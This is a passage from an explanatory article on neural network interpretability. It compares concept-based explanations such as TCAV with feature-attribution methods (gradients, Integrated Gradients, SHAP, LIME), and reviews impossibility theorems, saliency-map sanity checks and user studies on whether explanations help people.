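# Explaining Neural Networks by Latent Concepts Rather Than Input Features, and Why Concepts Are Hard to Locate in Activation Space

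## Inputs, activations and the two kinds of explanation

Concept-based explanation relates a neural network's decision to a property that people can recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or sarcasm in a review, and that the network may represent in its internal calculations. The more familiar methods identify the parts of the input that influenced the decision, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Researchers took up concept-based explanation because a single pixel means very little to a person. Much of their work since then has gone into the difficult task of finding a given concept among the thousands of numbers that a network computes.

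### Layers and activations

A neural network is a sequence of calculations called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Each later layer computes another list from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output. A typical layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers can therefore write down every step of a trained network's arithmetic without knowing what any of the intermediate numbers represent.

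Input features are the components of a network's input. In a photograph they are the pixels, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input. Activations change from one photograph to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one for each number. Nobody can picture such a space, but the formulas for length, distance and angle are the same as on paper, with more terms. This size is realistic for a language model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly available language models, gives 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for the smaller model, and 64 layers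 and a width of 5,120 for the larger.

A layer's activation space is the space of all activations the layer could produce. Each photograph produces one point in this space, and ten thousand photographs produce a cloud of points. Researchers who look for concepts hope that the cloud is ordered, so that photographs with stripes, for example, tend to lie further along one direction than photographs without them. A neuron, or single unit of the layer, supplies one number in each activation and therefore corresponds to one coordinate axis of the space.

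### Reading along a direction, and measuring sensitivity

Researchers use the dot product to measure how far an activation extends along a direction in activation space. A direction is a list of numbers the same size as the activation, scaled to have length 1, and the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In two dimensions, for example, the dot product of the activation (3, 4) with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. With (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the activation, it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. With (1, 0) it is 3, the value of the first neuron. Reading a single neuron is therefore a special case of measuring along a direction, and infinitely many directions don't correspond to any single neuron. If stripes had their own direction, the dot product with it would measure how strongly the activation represented stripes.

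The gradient measures how strongly an output responds to a small change. If a network's score for "zebra" goes up by 0.02 when one number in an activation goes up by 0.01 and the others stay the same, the sensitivity of the score to that number is 2. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities, one for each number. Its dot product with a direction is the sensitivity to a step in that direction. With a gradient of (2, −1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the rate is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 raises the score by about 0.04. This figure is approximate because a network's output is not linear. A gradient holds for small steps around one input, and it may be quite different for another photograph of a zebra.

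### Image classifiers and language models

An image classifier takes in a picture and computes a score for each possible label. Its decision is the label with the highest score. A language model takes in a sequence of word pieces and computes a score for every piece in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces, according to *Prompt Geometry* (2026). A language model writes a paragraph one piece at a time, so "one decision" usually means the choice of one word piece.

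The activations have different shapes too. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small calculation at every place in the picture. The result is a grid of numbers with a width, a height and a depth, and researchers commonly lay it out as a single list before they treat it as a point in space. Language models are nearly all transformers. In a transformer each word piece has its own list of numbers, and the list keeps the same length from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this list as a running total, which they call the residual stream. Every layer reads from the total, computes something, and adds its result back in:

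new total = old total + result of the attention block + result of the feed-forward block

The attention block brings in information from other word pieces' lists, and the feed-forward block then works on each list separately. After twenty layers, the activation is the word piece's starting list plus everything those layers have added. Elhage and colleagues put the length of this list at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *Prompt Geometry*, from November 2026, reports that current frontier models have the same structure and that the differences are in width, depth and training data.

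Whether a single neuron is a sensible place to look for a concept depends partly on where in the network it sits. The running total has no special coordinate axes. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Inside a feed-forward block, however, the simple rule acts on each number separately, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, treats the axes there as meaningful.

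Some image classifiers are also transformers. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, work with one that cuts a picture into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats word pieces.

### One zebra, two explanations

Suppose that a classifier receives a photograph of a zebra on grassland and gives its highest score to the label "zebra". Someone asks why.

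For an image, an explanation by input features is a map. A program gives every pixel an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the zebra output, and displays the scores as light and dark. The map might be bright over the animal's flank and neck and dark over the grass. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) phrases the question people bring to such a map as "Why did the model make this prediction for this input?" For a language model, the explanation is a passage of text with some words highlighted. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes it as a list of importance scores, one for each word piece. In her running example, a model checks a factual claim, and the highlighted words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

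Explaining a network by concepts means making statements such as "the zebra score depends on stripes." This example comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). In their method, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and finds a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. The analyst then computes whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. The network needs no label for stripes and no retraining. Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3, and used a statistical test to discard unreliable directions. For the zebra class, stripes ranked above the other textures they compared. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to compute such directions and also reports that stripes influence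 the zebra class.

Both explanations use almost the same mathematics. A simple pixel map uses the gradient of the zebra score with respect to each pixel. The stripe statement uses the gradient with respect to a layer's activation and takes its dot product with the stripe direction, which gives one number for each concept instead of one for each pixel. Kim and colleagues describe an explanation as a translation between the space in which the network operates, whose axes are things like pixels and neuron values, and the space in which people think, whose axes are concepts. They do not expect the translation to be complete.

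The map and the statement also leave out different information. A bright flank on the map shows where the influential pixels are, but it would look much the same whether the network relied on the stripes, the curve of the back or the contrast between black and white. The statement names a property without locating it in the image, and it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. Barez and colleagues add that attribution identifies which inputs matter without showing how the network processes them, and that concept methods usually establish only a correlation unless the researcher also changes something inside the network and observes the effect.

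A simpler way to test how a network recognises zebras is to alter the picture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, showed a network a person in zebra-patterned clothes, and it returned "zebra" with high confidence. For a horse, its confidence in "zebra" was low. They report that blending the two pictures increased the confidence in "zebra", and they concluded that the network relied mainly on texture and hardly at all on the animal's shape. This is weak evidence alone, because it comes from a handful of pictures and a network with only ten labels, but they also ran a larger test. They filtered the pictures to keep only the 5 percent of spatial frequencies (the coarse and fine repeating patterns that make up an image) that mattered most to each network for the class. A small network, ResNet18, still recognised 80 percent of the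 zebras, though it also labelled about 12 percent of the other pictures "zebra". Two larger networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, recognised only 16 and 6 percent of the filtered zebras. Evidence that one network recognises zebras by their stripes may therefore not apply to another.

### One decision, or all decisions of a kind

A pixel map explains the network's decision on one photograph, so researchers call it a local explanation. To learn from such maps how the network treats zebras in general, a person would have to look through many of them and form an impression. A global explanation covers a whole class of decisions at once. Kim and colleagues get one by repeating the stripe calculation on many zebra photographs and reporting the share for which a step towards stripes raises the zebra score. Eggen and colleagues, who adapted the method to transformers, used 200 photographs per class, so a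 result of 0.9 would mean that the score would rise for 180 of them. The calculation counts every rise equally, however small.

The distinction between local and global explanations is separate from the one between pixels and concepts, although pixel maps are usually local and the best-known concept scores are global. The stripe calculation on a single photograph, for example, is a local explanation in terms of a concept. Eggen and colleagues can break it down patch by patch to show which parts of the picture contribute to the sensitivity to a concept.

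A global explanation, which covers a whole class, may not explain the network's prediction for a single image. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for browsing a network's concepts, gives an example using GoogleNet. The three most influential concepts for the zebra class all involve stripes, but the network labeled one zebra photograph in the same data "llama". The zebras in it were very small, and the main concepts present were background ones such as grass and sky.

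### Faithful and persuasive explanations

"Because of the stripes" is a satisfying explanation of why a network recognised a zebra, but it calls for caution because most people would give the same answer about themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. If a network recognised zebras by the savannah behind them, the stripe explanation would be just as plausible, but false. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge will act on it.

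An explanation can help people do their work without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a third quality.

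Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could see that it matched the network's workings would not have needed it. Agreement between a person and a network is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The questionnaire in *Best of both worlds* (2021), a work on local and global explanations with concepts, asks participants whether they would call each picture a zebra and whether they expect the model to. The model was right on 92 percent of a set of zebra photographs, so on similar pictures a participant could predict most of its outputs just by recognizing zebras, without understanding how it worked.

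A test of faithfulness has to change something and compare the result with what the explanation implies. One such test erases the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to pass every test, because explanations lose information when they simplify. They ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and kinds of input. For example, the stripe explanation could be quite faithful for ResNet18 but poor for VGG16, or faithful for close-up photographs but useless for photographs of a distant herd.

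## Explanations by input features: what they compute and where they fail

Two attribution methods can produce quite different maps for the same photograph and network, partly because they compute different quantities. Readers therefore need to know which method produced a map in order to interpret it. Four of the best-known methods are gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME.

### Gradient maps

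A gradient map uses the gradient itself, a list of slopes, as its attributions. For a network's score S and an input x, the attribution of input feature i is

∂S(x) / ∂x_i

For the zebra photograph, this number measures how fast the zebra score would change if this pixel became slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixels, so the method takes little compute. A variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps.

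The slope can be zero even when the input feature matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input feature, whose output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is 0, so the gradient method gives the feature no credit, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A classifier's output may be similarly flat when it already assigns "zebra" a probability close to 1.

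### Integrated Gradients

To avoid this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input with a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of information. For image classifiers they suggest a completely black picture. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the slopes on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

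Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 (the black picture) to 1 (the photograph). The integral is F's average slope with respect to input feature i as the photograph fades in, and the factor in front is that feature's total change. In practice, a program approximates the integral by running 20 to 300 partly faded versions through the network. In the plateau example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the input feature gets credit for the whole output.

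Integrated Gradients calculates how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the network's score for a photograph and its score for a baseline image. The choice of baseline can change the attributions considerably. The formula gives an attribution of exactly 0 to any pixel with the same value in both images. With a black baseline, the purely black pixels in a zebra's stripes therefore get an attribution of 0, however much the network relies on them.

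Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated the attribution method's errors from the network's. One axiom requires networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions. They also proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight path, always treats interchangeable input features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, objects that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs are a good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to closely related methods, but a weaker reason to prefer it to all others.

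### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", uses a formula from economics for sharing the cost of a joint project among its participants. An input feature counts as present when it has its actual value, and as absent when it has the value from some other example, usually one from the training data. SHAP brings in the input features one at a time in a random order and records how much the output changes when input feature j arrives. It then averages this change over all possible orders and over many other examples. For a single other example, the formula is

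SHAP_j(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S and j present) − f(only S present) ]

where p is the number of input features, S runs through every set of input features without j, and |S| is the size of the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. SHAP answers the question "How much does this input feature add, on average, when it joins the others in a random order?" The number of sets doubles with every additional input feature, so programs work with a sample of them, and for images they usually treat blocks of pixels as units.

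SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on a very simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP considers changing the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in each possible order. The output rises only when the second change is made, and each number is changed second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

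LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") runs many slightly altered copies of the input through the network. It then fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the input features, to match the network's outputs around this input as closely as possible. The weights are the attributions, and they depend on how far the altered copies are from the original.

### Completeness, linearity and a misleading zero

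Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the output for the input minus the (average) output for the baseline. If the zebra score is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for a black baseline image, the attributions add up to 0.8. Many people regard completeness as a mark of quality, and it is useful when they care about the number itself, such as an insurance premium.

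The version of linearity that matters here comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) and applies to models that are a sum of functions, each using a single input feature. The attribution of a feature must be the same as if its own function were the whole model. For 3x₁ + x₂², for example, the attribution of x₂ depends only on x₂². Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader version, in which the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.

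Completeness can produce a misleading attribution even with one input feature. Take the function f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is 0 at both points, so any complete method must assign the input an attribution of f(1) − f(0) = 0. Integrated Gradients also gives 0, because the slope, 1 − 2x, averages 0 between 0 and 1. But at x = 1 the slope is −1, and reducing the input to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.09.

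The attribution of 0 doesn't show whether the output falls, rises or stays the same when the input increases a little. The function −x(1 − x), which has a slope of +1 at the same point, also has an attribution of 0, and so does a function that is 0 everywhere. The calculation is correct, because the output at 1 is the same as at the baseline. But it would be wrong to conclude that the input has no effect, because the attribution compares the output with its value at a distant baseline and doesn't measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

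Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this inference from cancer research. In an analysis of drug trials, Liu and colleagues (2021) interpreted SHAP-style values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem affects every complete and linear method. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one input feature changes by up to a certain amount. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital might ask whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

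They treat this as a hypothesis test. The user has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the model's output rises with the credit score or that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and applies some decision rule to them, which may include tossing a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that the rule answers "rises" when the output does rise, for whichever rising model gives the lowest probability.
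- Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "falls" when the output does fall, again for the least favourable model.

A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the model altogether gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem states that, with a complete and linear attribution method,

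specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every possible decision rule. This is the precise meaning of "no better than random guessing".

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input feature can vary continuously within a range around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, as a black image or a typical set of training data does. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that, for any model in it, the class also contains models that behave the same way near the input but follow various piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and all the common methods give the right answer for them.

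The idea of the proof can be shown with one input feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness makes the attribution equal to f(1) − f(0). Suppose one function rises near 1 and another falls near 1. The value of each function at 0 can be chosen freely without changing its behavior near 1, so both can have the same attribution, whether 0 or 5. A rule that uses only the attribution must therefore treat the two functions alike. Linearity extends the argument to many input features, because it allows a counterexample that is a sum of such one-input functions.

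A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary training ever produces such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one input feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict if increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

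SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed in many other cases. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods because the tests concerned individual pixels, ten at a time, while people who read a saliency map (another name for a pixel map) usually look at whole regions.

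### Ways around the theorem

The theorem does not apply to gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test based on the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the example above, the slope of −1 correctly predicts that the output rises when the input goes from 1 to 0.99. For a change from 1 to 0.2, it predicts a rise of 0.8, but the output rises by only 0.16.

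A user can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect at least 90 percent of cases where changing the pixels by 5 percent moved the output by more than 1 percent, without any false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of input features, so this is feasible for testing a specific suspicion but not every combination of pixels in a photograph.

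Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and shows that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. The paper proposes keeping only linearity, defining attributions for very simple functions where the right answer is clear, and building the attributions for a whole model from those.

Correlated input features cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here describes the ranking and is unrelated to the sum of the attributions.) The proof requires only that there are equally good models that rely on different input features. For example, if two columns of a table carry nearly the same information, one model may use the first and another the second.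 This matters for photographs too, because neighbouring pixels are often almost identical.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Well before these theorems, researchers had a more basic worry that some maps might have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those from trained networks. They expanded this workshop paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which became a standard reference.

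The main check replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working back towards the input. For the image classifier Inception v3, this took 17 steps. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing it. A second check trains networks on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed the check with random weights, but it was failed by Guided Backpropagation, which makes maps look cleaner by setting negative values to zero during the backward pass.

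*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares the failures to edge detection, which highlights the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Outlines often coincide with the object that a person expects the network to use, so the map looks convincing. Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. For example, for a linear model with random slopes, Integrated Gradients gives a noisy copy of the original picture.

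Later work weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly's reply to the workshop paper, found that Integrated Gradients passed when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, which the original had discarded. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified during the backward pass responded to random weights.

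Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that methods had failed the check partly because of the pictures used. When a picture shows one handwritten digit on an empty background, a good map highlights the digit for a trained network and may well do so for a network with random weights. They put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the check can be used to decide which of two methods is better.

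Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does extremely well on the check. The usual score rewards a method when its maps before and after randomizing the weights are dissimilar, and two unrelated noise patterns are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing weights near the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should stay dark there. When they compared methods by blurring parts of the picture and measuring the change in the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomizing weights.

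A map that doesn't depend on a network's weights still can't explain what the network learned. But a high similarity score no longer justifies rejecting a method, and a low score isn't evidence that the method's maps are faithful.

### Whether more correct attributions help people

Most of this research assumes that more correct attributions help people understand a model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They used curves instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on knowing what familiar objects look like. Each curve's class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap over the curve marked the stretch that supposedly determined the AI's decision.

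Baer and colleagues set the decisions themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation exactly and could shift the heatmap by a chosen amount. The heatmap covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the decisive stretch, and each participant saw only one of these levels. Participants first predicted the AI's decision on 20 curves, learning the right answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

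| Overlap of heatmap and decisive stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The two lowest groups did significantly worse than the group with perfect heatmaps but did not differ meaningfully from each other. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 14.8 percentage points lower to 1.7 points higher. A small improvement on a correctness benchmark therefore may or may not make a real difference to users.

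Even perfect heatmaps helped only some participants. Of the 51 people who had them, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the decisions, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. The heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what mattered there. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than chance.

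The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. It also used only one simple rule and one kind of error, a sideways shift, while the errors of real attribution methods may be less regular.

### What attributions still do well

Attributions are fast to compute and work on almost any kind of network, so they are useful for deciding where to look first. Barez and colleagues recommend them for triage, debugging and the early stages of an audit. If a map for an X-ray classifier is bright over a hospital's watermark, an auditor can test directly whether the watermark matters by covering it and running the classifier again. This test is practical because the map has narrowed thousands of pixels to one small region. It is riskier to infer that a dark region doesn't matter, since it may still affect the output, as the zero attribution for x(1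 − x) illustrates.

A map can also show that a network uses the surroundings of an object. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The leaf may be a sensible clue to the species, or the network may have learned a spurious correlation from the training data. An engineer would want to know about it either way.

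Text features are easier to read than pixels, and users can choose their size. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) computes SHAP values for whole phrases or sentences by removing them and running the language model again. In one example, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no when asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The two sentences with the highest attributions contained the relevant facts, and dividing the text more finely identified phrases such as the one about the restaurant's "signature and only dish".

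The tool also tests faithfulness by erasing the top-ranked phrases first, and on this test the finer division raised the score from 0.77 to 0.96. In a small study, ten people divided texts in their own way, and four experts then preferred the resulting explanations to those of two automatic methods in 64 percent of comparisons. In the restaurant example, the attributions support the claim that the model's answer depended on the right phrases, but not Boyle and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the model reasoned correctly.

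## The argument that concepts explain more

In the restaurant example, the highlighted sentences showed which parts of the text the model's answer depended on, but not what the model had made of them. Researchers who favour explanations by concepts see the same gap in attribution maps generally. Their argument has three premises:

- Premise 1: An explanation must use terms that its audience can reason with.
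- Premise 2: Single pixels and word pieces are not such terms.
- Premise 3: Networks represent and use properties that are, such as stripes or sarcasm.
- Conclusion: An explanation by concepts can therefore name what mattered to a decision, while an attribution map shows only where it was.

Kim and colleagues give this argument a mathematical form in the paper that introduced the stripe method, which they call TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They write the translation from the network's space, E_m, to the human space of concepts, E_h, as a function:

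g: E_m → E_h

The simplest kind of function is linear, which means that doubling an activation doubles the reading for each concept. The dot product with a concept direction is one example. TCAV constructs g one concept at a time, and the pictures that define a concept don't have to come from the network's training data. For instance, an analyst could define "curly" with pictures of hairstyles and textures.

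Nobody knows the axes of the human space, or whether people's concepts form a vector space at all, so this is more a way of stating the problem than a theory of human thought. It does show three ways the argument could fail: people may be unable to use the concepts they receive, the original pixels or words may already be good enough, or the network may rely on something that has no counterpart in the human space.

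### Terms that people can reason with

A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation of how it works, but nobody could use it to predict the network's decisions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) use this example in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* to illustrate a trade-off between including everything, which makes an explanation incomprehensible, and simplifying too much, which may make it misleading. They expect the most useful explanations to lie in between.

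Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, compare this with how words survive in a language. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. "Stripes" is useful because it applies to many photographs but not to most.

Some researchers would rather have an exact account, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it isn't clear whether an exact account would describe layers, single neurons, the program code, the silicon or the atoms. They also point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the worm. This is a good reason to doubt that a complete description is enough, but detail may still be useful. An engineer repairing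 a network may need much more of it than a doctor deciding whether to trust the network's diagnosis.

A more practical objection is that people cannot use many concepts at once. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, with 125 online participants and a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. Some participants looked at a picture and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. A program then scored each of four scene classes as a weighted sum of the marked concepts, and the class with the highest score counted as the prediction of the network's output. Other participants saw ten example pictures for each class instead of a list of concepts.

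| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions of the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The study used only pictures for which marking the concepts correctly would have led to the network's actual output, so the wrong predictions in the concept groups came from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Participants given eight concepts did less than five percentage points better than those given example pictures, and individual participants varied far more than that.

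The often-quoted limit of 32 concepts comes mainly from a second part of the study, in which participants saw how many of the network's predictions each version explained correctly and then chose how many concepts they would prefer. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. The limit therefore reflects what people prefer rather than a sharp drop in their performance, and recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8. The methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined use far more concepts, from 112 to 1,197.

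One reply is to show people only the few concepts that matter most, though this explains fewer decisions correctly. Another is that the participants had a harder task than users of concept explanations often have, because they had to find each concept in the picture themselves. By contrast, someone who reads "the zebra score depends on stripes" has to understand only one concept and one result.

### Captions and photographs

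Some of the evidence that people misread attribution maps comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues controlled what a network could learn from. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, so every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of wrong captions. Each network could learn to rely on the photograph, the caption or both.

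To find out whether the networks relied on the photograph or the caption, they tested them on pictures without captions. A network should still do well on these only if it relied on the photograph. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the photograph, however reliable the captions had been in training. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the photograph when the captions had been less reliable. The TCAV scores for "photograph" and "caption" closely matched this pattern.

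Then 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at attribution maps for two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the photograph and the caption each were to the network, and stated how confident they were.

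People identified the more important of the two only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They reported being very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

This is strong evidence that people could not learn from these maps what the networks relied on. It is weaker evidence for concepts, because no participant saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared people's reading of the maps with the computed scores themselves. Two scores would be hard to misread when one is clearly higher than the other, but a study would have to confirm that.

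The experiment also doesn't test the distinction between "where" and "what". The caption was at the bottom of the picture and the cab was not, so anyone who knew where the network's evidence was would also have known what it was. The maps should have worked well for this task. Their failure suggests that they were unfaithful or hard to read, not that location is the wrong kind of information.

### Where and what

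Colin and colleagues tested the usefulness of attribution maps directly, in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied a few pictures together with a network's decisions, and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. Some of them saw attribution maps while they were learning, and others saw none. Nobody saw a map during the test, because a map might give the answer away. The measure of usefulness was

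utility = accuracy of people who learned with explanations / accuracy of people who learned without them

so that a value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. There were three rounds of learning, with five pictures in each, and a test of seven pictures after every round.

The experiment used three pairs of classes, each for a different purpose:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network classified the animals by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
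- **Two families of leaves.** Their outlines did not distinguish them, so participants had to learn a strategy from the network that a layperson would not know, based on details such as veins and leaf edges.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** A standard network often confused these two species, and participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

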